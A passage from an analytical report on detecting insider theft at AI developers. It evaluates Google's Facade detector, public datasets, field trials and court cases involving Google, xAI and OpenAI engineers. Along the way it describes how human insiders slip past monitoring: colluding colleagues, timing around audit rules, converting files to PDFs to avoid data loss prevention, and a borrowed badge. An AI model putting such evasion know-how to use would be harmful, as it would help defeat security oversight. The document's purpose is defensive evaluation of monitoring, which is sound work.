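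Kantchelian and colleagues consider this safe as long as an attacker finds it much harder to control several accounts than one. But in the tested system they set *m* to 1 to save computing time, so a single colleague's activity is enough to clear an event. Two teammates who stole together could hide each other's thefts. An insider acting alone might also wait until a teammate had a good reason to open the same kind of file.

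The events that remain go into the person's risk score, which covers the past seven days and counts only the most anomalous action in each cluster. Actions belong to the same cluster if their resource embeddings are close together. Because all the action towers use the same embedding space, a document, a database table and an internal website used by the same people can fall into one cluster. An analyst who opens the case can also use the clusters to sort the person's activity.

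Google's engineers again made artificial attackers to tune the filter and the clustering. They picked a random employee, took up to 33 of that person's actions of each type, and mixed them into the record of another random employee. They made 100 such attackers and used an automatic search to find the settings that ranked them highest. These settings therefore suit cases where one account shows two people's jobs, which resembles a hijacked account or a snooping employee more than a thief who stays within one job.

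### The two-week exercise

Google runs an internal program in which volunteers spend two weeks carrying out a supervised attack. Fifteen full-time employees took part in the exercise that Kantchelian and colleagues used. Most were software engineers, and all were interested in security and knew Google's internal tools.

The volunteers had to use their existing access to look for sensitive information outside their normal area of work. They chose among four goals: information about a media-sharing platform, including its finances and ranking algorithms; designs and schedules for an unreleased hardware product; AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights; and security research, such as undisclosed software vulnerabilities. Up to four people worked on each goal and could help one another. Google gave them no detailed plan or list of files, which kept the attacks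 partly independent of the detector's developers.

The volunteers recorded their actions and wrote reports. Investigators then searched Facade's data for the matching events and found 980. They left out anything that was part of a volunteer's usual work or was not clearly connected to the attack.

| Kind of resource | AI research | Hardware product | Security research | Media-sharing platform | All targets |
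|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 60 | 123 | 54 | 21 | 258 |
| Database tables | 5 | 8 | 3 | 20 | 36 |
| Internal websites and services | 260 | 176 | 123 | 127 | 686 |
| All kinds | 325 | 307 | 180 | 168 | 980 |

AI research produced the most events, but the counts don't separate weights from papers and code, so they don't show whether anyone accessed a checkpoint.

The detector had to find these 980 events among roughly 100 million others from the rest of the company. Its training data ended 90 days before the exercise began, so none of it came from the attack. Kantchelian and colleagues trained the model five times to check that the results didn't depend on one lucky run.

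### What Facade found

Attacks are so rare that the share of events analysts must audit to reach one is almost the same as the false positive rate. Kantchelian and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable, and the main results look like this:

| What analysts audit | Amount | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring events | 3 in 1,000,000 | The top-ranked attack event |
| Highest-scoring events | 1 in 100,000 | 4 attack events, all aimed at the hardware product |
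| Highest-scoring events | 1 in 10,000 | Nearly 10% of the hardware events, and at least one event for three of the four targets |
| Highest-ranked people | 10 a day | 3 to 4 of the 15 attackers |

The first row shows the 0.0003% false positive rate that Google advertises. This rate applies to the single most conspicuous attack event, and in a pool of 100 million events, about 300 harmless ones could still rank higher. At that setting, the detector catches about one in 980 attack events. Kantchelian and colleagues defend the focus on a few events by arguing that one confirmed hit would start an investigation that could uncover the rest. They also point out that many of the missed events were innocuous in themselves, such as looking up possible victims in the staff directory.

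In the written results, the hardware product is the easiest target for detection, but there is no recall figure for AI research. AI research may be harder because Facade was much better at spotting suspicious document access than suspicious requests to internal websites and services, and such requests made up 80% of the AI research events, against 57% for hardware. At the strictest settings, filtering out activity shared with colleagues cut the false positive rate for these requests by a factor of more than 20. Without the filter, Facade would have caught none of them at an audit rate of 1 in 10,000. The filter also nearly halved the number of audits needed for database tables but made no noticeable difference for documents.

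Even auditing 1 in 10,000 events would mean reviewing thousands a day at Google. The top-ranked events also tend to be unrelated, so analysts tire from constantly switching between cases. Kantchelian and colleagues judged this too laborious for daily use, so they rank people as well.

To test the ranking of people, the researchers simulated analysts who each day investigate the highest-ranked people not audited in the previous seven days. With ten audits a day, the analysts reached three or four of the 15 attackers, depending on the training run. Random selection would find about 0.02 attackers on average over two weeks. Ranking people by the sum, average or maximum of their scores, instead of by clustering, would have required orders of magnitude more audits for similar results, so much of Facade's success at this stage comes from the clustering.

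But Facade missed 11 or 12 of the 15 attackers. Google's claim that Facade detects attackers at a false positive rate below 0.01% is accurate for this budget, since ten people are less than 0.01% of the workforce, but recall at that rate was only 20% to 27%. The sample is also so small that the true recall could be anywhere from roughly 5% to 50%, even if the 15 attackers were independent cases. Some of them were working together, which makes the range wider still.

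The rule against repeat audits raised recall at every budget that Kantchelian and colleagues tried. But with the simpler scoring methods, analysts sometimes investigated a volunteer during a period without attack activity and then skipped that person the following week, when the attack was under way. If a company used this rule, an insider who learned of an investigation would also know when another could not happen.

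### What the exercise left out

The exercise sent volunteers outside their normal area of work, which is the situation Facade's design handles best. A salesperson looking for unpublished AI papers has a low lift with nearly everything they open, but a researcher who takes a checkpoint from their own project does not. Kantchelian and colleagues state that Facade cannot detect access that is directly relevant to an employee's work.

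The volunteers also followed company policy and took nothing out of Google, so the exercise covers searching and reading but not copying, encrypting or sending. A real thief would have to do some of those things and might leave more evidence, but other tools would have to detect it because Facade records only that someone accessed a file.

The simulation counted an attacker as detected if an analyst audited them during a period of attack activity, even if the evidence was only two or three odd documents. A real analyst usually comes from outside the employee's team and may not know whether the employee had a reason to open those documents. The three or four attackers counted as detected are therefore the most that these audits could have caught, and actual recall would be lower if an analyst accepted a false explanation from any of them.

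Kantchelian and colleagues don't describe any volunteer trying to fool the detector by spreading the search over months or arranging meetings with the target team. The test lasted two weeks, which would have been too short for a patient approach.

It is unclear how well the results would carry over to a smaller AI developer. At a company with 2,000 employees, five audits a day would cover 0.25% of the staff, at least 25 times the share that Google's ten audits cover, which should raise recall. But people at a small company work with a larger share of their colleagues and open a larger share of its files, so fewer combinations of employee and file would look unusual. Facade would also have less history to learn from.

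Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo (2025) presented an open-source version of Facade in *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. It includes the model's code and sample code for preparing the logs, but not the trained model or Google's data, which would reveal usernames and the number of temporary workers and contractors. Outsiders can therefore test the method on their own logs but cannot check the results of Google's exercise.

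## What public datasets and earlier field trials show

Employers rarely share logs of what their staff do, so most published accuracy figures for insider-threat detectors come from simulated companies. A few research teams have added staged thefts to the logs of real employees.

### The CERT dataset

The most common simulation is the CERT Insider Threat dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. It began as test data for Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. Glasser and Lindauer (2013), in *Bridging the Gap*, describe how they made it.

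Their software first creates a company with departments, projects and friendships. It gives each employee computers, files, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, then generates the logs that monitoring software on those computers would record in 500 days. Some traits affect others. For example, layoffs lower the remaining employees' job satisfaction, which makes them less punctual.

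To add an attack, the team wrote a short story with advice from counterintelligence experts and turned it into log entries. In one story, layoffs shrink an employee's group, and the angry employee uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain. In the logs, the coworkers' records stop, the employee's login times become less regular, and the uploads follow. The team wrote each scenario individually, so the data contains few distinct attacks.

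*Insight-LLM* (2025) gives the sizes of two versions, both covering January 2010 to June 2011:

| Version | Employees | Logged activities | Malicious activities | Malicious employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r4.2 | 1,000 | 32.8 million | 7,316 | 70 |
| r5.2 | 2,000 | 79.9 million | 10,306 | 99 |

Researchers often choose r4.2 because it has so many malicious employees. They make up 7% of the workforce, probably far more than in a real company, but only about one activity in 4,500 is malicious. Version r6.2 has just five malicious employees, two of whom act on a single day.

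The 70 insiders in r4.2 follow only three scripts, so a detector that finds all of them has been shown to work against only three kinds of attack. Thirty insiders who had not previously worked late or used removable drives start doing both and upload data to WikiLeaks. Another thirty look for a new job and copy files to a removable drive before they leave. The last ten are disgruntled system administrators who capture a supervisor's password and send an alarming email from the supervisor's account.

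### Two detectors from 2026

Angdembay tested a language model's anomaly scores on 42,468 days from the 70 insiders in r4.2 and 79 other simulated employees. The model had not trained on any of these employees. A model may better predict people it has trained on, so if this one had trained on the harmless employees but not on the insiders, the insiders could have looked suspicious even on their ordinary days.

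Angdembay reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen day of misuse scores higher than a randomly chosen normal day. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Across all employees, the detector reached 0.66 on the full text and 0.84 on behavior alone, nearly the same as when it compared one person's days with each other.

Angdembay gives no recall or false positive rate, and neither can be calculated from the AUC alone. A rough estimate is possible by assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless days follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.84, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless days would then catch about 18% of harmful ones, and a threshold that flags 0.1% would catch about 5%.

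Cain and Beadles (2026), in *Mask-Based Window-Level Insider Threat Detection for Campaign Discovery*, evaluated an autoencoder that separates whether there was any activity from how much there was. For each user, they trained it on the earliest 80% of the normal periods before an attack and tested it on the remaining normal periods and all the attacks.

Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages precision over all levels of recall. It was 0.71 for one-day windows and up to 0.84 when they combined the scores of several windows. They also report that, at some settings, the detector found some attacks without raising any false alarms.

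These figures come from an unusually favorable population. Cain and Beadles kept only employees who carry out an attack at some point in the simulation. They also kept only attacks lasting between a day and a week, and this limit excluded one of the three scripts. They argue that UEBA should compare people with their own past, and that including everyone else would mix signs of an attack with differences between people. That is a reasonable way to study which of a person's days look harmful, but a company also has to work out whom to examine, and Cain and Beadles acknowledge that their test doesn't cover this.

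Leaving out employees who never attacked can greatly raise a detector's measured precision. In a hypothetical test with 100 harmful periods and 1,000 harmless ones, a detector flags 70 of the harmful periods and 10 of the harmless ones, so its precision is 88%. If the test also included 100,000 periods from employees who never attacked, and the detector flagged 1% of those too, its precision would fall to about 6%.

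### Why good scores on CERT may not carry over

The way researchers divide the data can give a detector information that a real security team wouldn't have. The selection by Cain and Beadles does this because it requires knowing who the attackers are. Splitting the data by date avoids training on the future. *Insight-LLM*, for example, trains and tunes on 2010 and tests on the first half of 2011, so the same employees appear in both periods, much as they would at a company with a year of history on its staff. But if a detector learns from labeled attacks, a split by date can put the start of one insider's attack in the training data and the rest in the test data.

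A detector that learns only from harmless activity may still depend on a dataset's labels to keep attacks out of its training data. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) trains on CERT data containing no attacks, and both 2026 detectors also exclude attacks. A company cannot do this reliably with its own logs, so if someone is already stealing, the theft may become part of the baseline.

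Kantchelian and colleagues criticize CERT because its harmless activity is randomly sampled under fixed assumptions, while real employees are far more varied and unpredictable. Splitting the data carefully doesn't fix this. Real employees start working late to meet a deadline, or begin using a removable drive for a presentation. If the simulation has too few of these harmless changes, nearly every change is an attack, and the measured false positive rate will be too low. Kantchelian and colleagues add that even the rates reported for CERT are often around 1%, which would be unacceptable at Google.

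Glasser and Lindauer acknowledged these limits. They had no comparable real logs, so they chose most of the simulation's settings ad hoc. Although they deliberately added inconsistencies, the data was still much cleaner than the real logs that ADAMS later used.

The CERT dataset can show whether a detector finds the 0.1% of employees who use removable drives most often, but not whether those employees are more likely to be thieves, because the dataset's makers decided how thieves behave. Similarly, a detector that treats irregular login times as a warning sign may do well on CERT simply because the software that generated the data makes unhappy employees less punctual.

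CERT also simulates the wrong kind of work for an AI developer. It covers logins, removable drives, files, email and web browsing in an ordinary office, but it has no researchers whose work includes reading checkpoints or running jobs on a computing cluster.

Newer simulations may produce more varied behavior. Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat defenses* (2025) describes Chimera, a research-stage AI tool for generating large insider-threat datasets. Chimera's data would need to be checked against real logs, which CERT's makers could not do with their own data.

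### ELICIT: staged thefts in real traffic

Researchers can get realistic harmless behavior by recording it. *elicit* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) describes a research prototype, partly developed at the nonprofit research organization MITRE, for finding insiders who look at information unrelated to their jobs. Sensors collected traffic on a large company's internal network for 284 days. From this traffic, the researchers reconstructed 91 million actions, such as reading, searching and printing, by more than 3,900 users.

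ELICIT had 76 detectors. Some compared a person's activity with their own past or their peers' activity, for instance to find someone opening an unusual number of documents within 15 minutes. Others looked for specific signs, such as searching for the word "proprietary" or printing on a different floor. Experts on insider cases estimated how strongly each sign pointed to a malicious insider, and a Bayesian network combined these estimates into a daily score for each person.

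A red team, a group that plays the attacker, worked separately from the developers. Its members used their own accounts to collect material they didn't need for their jobs, such as internal financial reports or aviation documents. They chose their own methods and timing. An intermediary removed their actions from the logs, then put back one attack at a time and told the developers only which month to examine.

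The red team carried out eight attacks, but the researchers excluded two because a wrong setting had routed the traffic around the sensors. In the remaining six, the attackers were active on 19 days, and ELICIT flagged them on 16 of those, a recall of 84% by day. On an average day it also flagged 23 of 1,548 active users, a false positive rate of 1.5%.

The ranking was better than that rate suggests. On 15 of the 19 days, the attacker ranked first or second in the company. Two investigations a day would have caught five of the six attackers, four of them on their first day. This is much better than Facade's three or four of 15 attackers, though the workforce was far smaller.

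But the attacks were fairly easy to separate from ordinary work. The red team had instructions not to mix ordinary work into its attacks, and every attack that ELICIT detected involved a large amount of activity. Volume doesn't fully explain the scores, since Maloof and Stephens found almost no correlation between score and number of actions among flagged users. The experts who set the thresholds also knew this network and its users, and a new UEBA customer may not have experts with that knowledge.

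ELICIT missed one attack, the one most like a theft of model weights. A red-team member collected proprietary software from an internal repository over two days and ranked only 149th and 238th. The sensors had recorded the activity, but the researchers had built their detectors for documents and had none for that server.

Administrative staff were 10% of the users but accounted for 39% of the false alarms, because their normal work involved a lot of activity across many parts of the organization. Maloof and Stephens report that analysts could clear false alarms quickly using the background information ELICIT displayed.

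### Same task, different intent

The attackers in ELICIT's test had different intentions and a different task from other employees. Caputo, Maloof and Stephens (2009), in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets*, write that this work led MITRE to run an experiment on how malicious insiders use information differently from honest employees.

For *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (2009), Caputo, Stephens and colleagues recruited 61 MITRE employees and randomly assigned each a malicious or benign role. Participants in both roles were to imagine that they had money trouble and needed to research a topic. In the malicious role, they had accepted a better-paid job that required them to bring inside information about a sensitive contract. In the benign role, they were researching for an important team and could earn a promotion. Participants thought they were helping to test software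 against keystroke logging, and the supervisor didn't know the purpose either. Each had up to ten hours over a week on a monitored laptop.

Malicious participants gathered as much as they could and handed over an average of 375 megabytes, compared with 69 for benign participants. They tended to keep whole documents, while benign participants selected and organized what they found. Malicious participants also split the work into more sessions and sometimes opened copies saved by a search engine instead of the original pages, apparently to avoid monitoring.

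The experiment didn't test a detector, so it produced no data on alert volume. It also couldn't show how theft looks when mixed with daily work, because participants refused monitoring software on their own laptops and used separate ones. The difference in volume between thieves and honest staff may disappear for model weights, because a researcher who needs a checkpoint copies the whole file, as a thief would, while an employee working from a folder of documents can summarize it.

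MITRE later repeated the idea on its live network. In 2018, 150 employees searched for and collected sensitive information in the office. In 2021, another 150 did so from home and also sent it out of the company. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes three groups in the 2021 experiment: people with a benign reason, people told to send the information to a competitor, and experts in cyber defense or attack who were told to do the same. Sensors recorded their computer use for the week of the task and the weeks before and after.

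MITRE concluded that anomaly detection and data loss prevention "were not helpful for detecting insider risk". It found combinations of specific warning signs more promising. MITRE (2024) also analyzed both experiments together and reported that malicious employees searched for and collected information differently from benign ones.

The finding on anomaly detection appears in a short summary without recall or false positive rates, so it is weak evidence about any particular product. The study's design may also explain much of the finding. Both the benign and the malicious groups had to find sensitive information and send it outside, which was probably unusual for most of them. A detector that compares each person with their own past would tend to flag both groups, because they differed mostly in intent.

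### PRODIGAL: thousands of monitored employees

ADAMS also used real data. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes PRODIGAL, a prototype by the contractor SAIC and four universities. The researchers worked with anonymized logs of about 5,500 employees at an undisclosed company. Monitoring software on each computer recorded roughly 1,000 actions per person per day.

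A red team led by CERT, the group behind the simulated dataset, wrote attacks based on known cases. It picked real employees whose habits suited each role and added invented actions to their logs. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* (Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues) describes the scripts as episodes of a fictional crime series. The developers received the answers only after submitting their results for the month.

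In the main attack, three colleagues conspired to steal intellectual property and start their own company. The red team added attack activity to 98 person-days from 13 employees in September 2012 and to 44 person-days from six employees in October.

The general detector with the highest AUC for single person-days reached 0.970 in September and 0.979 in October. It learned to tell real days from artificial ones, in which each measurement came from a separate random draw. The best version compared each day with the same person's other days in the month. A second detector looked for one specific kind of theft, in which a leader recruits others to steal parts of a project. Its AUCs were only 0.806 and 0.789, but it was much better near the top of the list, as figures from Senator and colleagues show:

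| Person-days reviewed in the month | Per working day (20 days) | General detector, September | Leader detector, September | General detector, October | Leader detector, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 2 of 98 | 9 of 98 | 2 of 44 | 6 of 44 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 of 98 | 12 of 98 | 2 of 44 | 7 of 44 |
| 500 | 25 | 3 of 98 | 43 of 98 | 5 of 44 | 12 of 44 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 11 of 98 | 46 of 98 | 11 of 44 | 12 of 44 |
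| 5,000 | 250 | 72 of 98 | 48 of 98 | 37 of 44 | 15 of 44 |

The general detector had an AUC above 0.97, but when analysts reviewed five person-days per working day, it found two harmful person-days each month. Analysts had to review 250 per working day for it to find most of the harmful ones. AUC gives equal weight to the whole ranking, most of which no analyst will read, so AUC alone is weak evidence of whether a security team could use a detector.

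The leader detector did well because its developers had roughly guessed the red team's plan without seeing it. It ignored 33 of the harmful person-days in September because they didn't fit its assumptions. An AI developer could write similar detectors for the ways someone might steal a checkpoint, but each would help only against the methods its developers had anticipated.

If the system compares each day with the rest of the month, it also cannot produce the final ranking until the month is over, which is too late to stop a theft of model weights. Senator and colleagues said PRODIGAL was not yet ready for deployment.

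In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (2014), Young, Memory and colleagues extended the tests to eight months and 27 attacks based on 13 scenarios. The best detector changed from month to month, and nobody could identify it without already knowing where the attacks were, so the team combined several detectors automatically. The combination had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.90, always at least 90% of the best single detector's.

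For the two October conspiracies, the first harmful person-day ranked 13th and 17th out of about 150,000. The invented actions were only about 0.5% of the conspirators' activity that month, so a theft can stand out even when it is a small share of someone's logged activity. Young and colleagues attribute the high ranks to a surge in file activity over five consecutive days. However, these ranks come from the detector that performed best, and a security team wouldn't have known beforehand to trust it. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* later reported on 16 months of data from the same kind of test.

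### Tests of commercial products

ELICIT and PRODIGAL were research prototypes, so their results are weak evidence of how accurate current UEBA products are. A vendor's detection rate is only a claim unless the vendor also states who designed the attacks, how many harmless people were in the logs and how many alerts analysts had to review. Kantchelian and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, Facade is the only proposed insider-threat detector with few enough false alarms for a large company. That claim also calls for caution because it compares rates that different teams measured on different data.

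No one appears to have published an independent test of UEBA on an AI developer's staff, although companies may have run such tests privately. Google's exercise with Facade comes closest, but Google employees ran every part of it.

An AI developer could test a product on its own logs much as ELICIT's researchers did. An outside red team would stage several thefts, an intermediary would tell the vendor only which month to examine, and the developer would count how many of the thieves the product flagged within the daily audit budget. At least one of the thefts should involve a researcher copying a checkpoint from their own project, a case none of these trials included.

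## How known insider cases at AI developers came to light

Researchers can count what a detector missed only when the thefts are staged. For real thefts, court papers from three cases, at Google, xAI and OpenAI, give dates for what the employee did and when the company found out. A jury convicted the Google engineer of stealing trade secrets. The account of the xAI case comes from the company's own lawsuit, and the OpenAI engineer has been charged but not tried. None of the three cases is known to have involved model weights.

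### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for the data centers where it trains and runs AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the centers' hardware and software, and about the AI models they supported.

Between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied material from the original files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors wrote that this helped him avoid immediate detection. A PDF made from a note is a new file and may lack the original's name and confidentiality label, so data loss prevention software has less to recognize.

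The amount of data was probably small, too. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) puts the trial evidence at over 2,000 pages, or about two pages per file. PDFs of that length are often under a megabyte, so the whole collection may have been smaller than one gigabyte. The copying averaged about three files a day over the 346 days. An alarm for 100-gigabyte uploads would not have gone off. A thief could not steal model weights this way, because a 600-gigabyte checkpoint is too large to paste into a note.

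Opening the documents may not have looked unusual either, because Ding had permission to read them by both sides' accounts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), his lawyers argued at trial that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Both statements could be true, since the government counted only 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

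Google's data loss prevention system logged certain transfers, and the company recorded employees' uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also kept a database of badge scans, two-factor logins and the internet addresses employees connected from. Automated tools and human analysts regularly checked this database for signs of malicious activity.

### The upload that Google noticed

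On about December 2, 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed this upload within six days, though prosecutors don't say which tool or person detected it. On December 8, Ding told a Google investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He also signed an affidavit stating that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from his job.

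He didn't mention the 1,000 files he had uploaded the previous year. Google already had records of those uploads but, according to the prosecutors' timeline, didn't search them until three weeks later. Facade's design relies on one confirmed hit leading investigators to the rest of an insider's activity, but here the first hit led to an interview and a signed statement without exposing the earlier uploads.

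Ding used the three weeks to prepare to leave. He booked a one-way flight to Beijing on December 14 and resigned on December 26. According to China Money Network, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which would be after the affidavit.

The first sign of the main theft came from outside Google's logs. On about December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as CEO of a Chinese startup, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. This was about 587 days after his first upload and 241 days after the last one in that series. Google then suspended his network access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, which revealed the uploads.

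The search depended on old records. If Google had kept only one year of logs, it would have missed roughly the first seven months of uploads. If it had reviewed only the previous 180 days when Ding resigned, it would have found only the December files, because the earlier uploads had stopped 238 days before his resignation.

### Location checks and a borrowed badge

According to prosecutors, one of Google's automated checks generates an "Impossible Location Signal" and notifies the security team if an employee's badge opens a door in one place while the employee's account connects from an internet address registered somewhere else. Google also told employees to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically limited network access for people traveling to certain countries, including China.

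On December 4, 6 and 8, 2023, another employee scanned Ding's badge at his US office while Ding was in China. Bloomberg Government identifies this person as one of Ding's former interns. The investigator interviewed Ding on the same date as the last scan.

The badge scans made Ding look present to anyone who read the attendance records, but they should also have made the automated check more likely to catch him. The check compares login locations with badge scans, so it could flag a login from China only if his badge had been scanned in the US. Ding could have avoided the mismatch by not logging in on those days, or by connecting through a service that gave him an American internet address. The prosecutors' account of that December doesn't mention a location signal, so it is unclear whether the check failed, had nothing to compare or raised an alert that nobody pursued.

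On December 29, Google found out about the scans by watching camera footage of the entrance. A badge log records only which card opened the door, so Google needed the footage to see who was holding it.

Ding had also spent almost five months in China, from October 2022 to March 2023, during the first series of uploads. In December 2022 he began meeting investors there on behalf of another startup, which had offered to make him chief technology officer. None of this led Google to discover the uploads at the time.

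### What the courts decided about Ding

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A federal judge threw out part of the conviction on August 20, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* explains that the judge acquitted him of the espionage charges and upheld the theft conviction. The judge ruled that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft but did not prove that Ding intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

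Each theft count carries up to ten years in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Unless the appeal succeeds, the verdict establishes that he stole trade secrets, but the jury didn't have to decide how well Google's monitoring worked. The account of that monitoring comes mainly from the prosecutors' timeline.

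The judge's description also matters for detection, because Ding went undiscovered for 19 months even though he moved files from a company laptop to a cloud account in his own name. A more careful thief with the same access might have gone undiscovered for longer.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleges that Li copied confidential files on July 25, 2025, and that it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs. Li had left the company by then. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, where he had accepted a job. A temporary order of this kind preserves the situation while a case proceeds, and doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

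If xAI's account is correct, it first learned of the theft from its logs, without a tip or a confession. The delay was 17 days, compared with Google's 587. But the two figures aren't a fair comparison of the companies' monitoring, because Ding disguised his files and uploaded them gradually, while xAI's allegation centers on a single day.

Routine reviews also delay detection, however accurate the detector is. If analysts review logs every 30 days, a theft on a random day goes unnoticed for 15 days on average, even if they recognize every theft they see. Daily reviews would cut the average to half a day, but analysts would have to work through new alerts every day.

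After 17 days, a company can still demand documents back or ask a court to keep the former employee away from a competing project, but neither step would undo a theft of model weights.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The OpenAI case began on September 30, 2026, when staff found a small audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the recorder was wrapped in toilet paper, and OpenAI determined that it had been there since about September 28.

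Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, hid it there. He had no authority to enter the room or join its meetings. Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He is presumed innocent.

OpenAI had no camera in the room when the recorder was placed there, but it had installed one by October 5. Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reports the FBI's account of that day. The new camera recorded Alfozan looking behind the television at 1:20 p.m. He also left a bag in a printer room, where security staff found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder of the same make, which they removed. When Alfozan collected the bag the next day, he sent the company a list of missing items that included cash and sunglasses but not a recorder.

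Older footage from cameras elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. On September 28, he was there from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. The FBI says someone compiled the recorder's software that same day.

OpenAI also had logs of an internal AI agent that helps employees with everyday tasks. According to the FBI, about six weeks before the recorder appeared, Alfozan asked this agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the complaint also describes questions about calendars and "leadership and exec" locations. If the account is accurate, these questions suggest planning, which the camera footage alone could not show because an employee can have many reasons to walk past a room.

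OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about whether those prompts had triggered an alert before the discovery. Even a good detector might have given them a low score. Any employee may need to find a room to meet a visitor, and Alfozan had been at the company for only about a year. Executives' assistants and event staff would ask similar things every day. Engineers probably ask less often where executives meet, so a comparison with his peer group might have flagged the prompts.

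A second set of prompts would have been harder for OpenAI to see by monitoring its employees. Between September 24 and 30, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask for help building a "continuous audio recorder" with an encrypted memory card. Some prompts asked about the specific device, including its MAC address, a number that identifies a piece of network hardware. The FBI connected the account to Alfozan through shared identifiers and internet addresses, and prosecutors have not charged his wife. It isn't publicly known whether the chatbot was OpenAI's ChatGPT. If it was, OpenAI might hold the prompts as customer records, but they would not normally be part of an employee's baseline.

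OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the device and identify who planted it (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). The new camera and the bag pointed to the same person, so it is hard to tell how much the models helped.

There is no public evidence that the device recorded a conversation, because nobody could recover or decrypt the files on the memory card when OpenAI copied it. OpenAI said in October that the incident did not involve a loss of model weights, source code or customer data. But in November, prosecutors also accused Alfozan of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

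Alfozan's lawyer disputes the wider theory. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarizes CNBC's reporting, quotes a defense motion that said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume the investigation was over. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reported that a judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond.

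In this case, UEBA would be best able to detect the alleged Dropbox uploads, because uploads usually leave a record. Photographing a screen with a personal phone leaves no record on the company's systems.

### Why logs helped more after the discovery

Investigators got much of their evidence against Ding and Alfozan from logs, but only after they had learned some other way where to look. Logs can be nearly useless for discovering a case even if they later provide decisive evidence.

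Suppose that 50 people at a company of 5,000 ask an internal assistant about executive meeting rooms in a given month. Analysts who can investigate five people a day would need ten working days to check them all, and would probably find an innocent reason for each. If someone then finds a recorder in one of the rooms, investigators have a place and a date to look for in the same logs. They can check which of the 50 were near that room on the day somebody planted the recorder, which might narrow the list to two.

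Ding's case was similar. Once Google knew about the startup, it had to search only one employee's uploads and had good reason to treat each file as suspicious. The same search across the whole workforce would have returned everyone who had ever sent a work file to a personal account, most of them probably careless or innocent.

This pattern may partly reflect which cases reach a court. Court cases leave out thefts that nobody has discovered, including recent ones that will take a long time to discover. If someone began stealing in July 2026 and the company took as long to notice as Google did with Ding, it would discover the theft in February 2028. The known delays therefore probably understate the typical delay.

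Successful detection can also go unreported. A company that stops an upload on the first day may dismiss the employee and say nothing, because it has lost little and a lawsuit would attract attention. Three court cases are therefore no basis for estimating recall or for concluding that logs provide the first signal in a third of thefts.

The cases provide even less evidence about particular products. Google was already using Facade when Ding began his uploads, but no public source reports whether Facade scored his activity, so his case is not evidence for or against Facade.

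The table shows the number of days from the first known or alleged act until the company discovered that conduct. Ding appears twice because Google discovered his two series of uploads separately.

| Case | Access held | Monitoring in place | First signal | Days to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, uploads from May 2022 to May 2023 | Data-center documents related to his job | Transfer logs, data loss prevention, badge and login checks | News of his startup presentation | 587 |
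| Ding, upload in December 2023 | Same | Same | Google detected the upload | 6 or fewer |
| Li, alleged copying in July 2025 | Confidential files he could reach as an engineer | Activity logs with routine reviews | A log review after he left | 17 |
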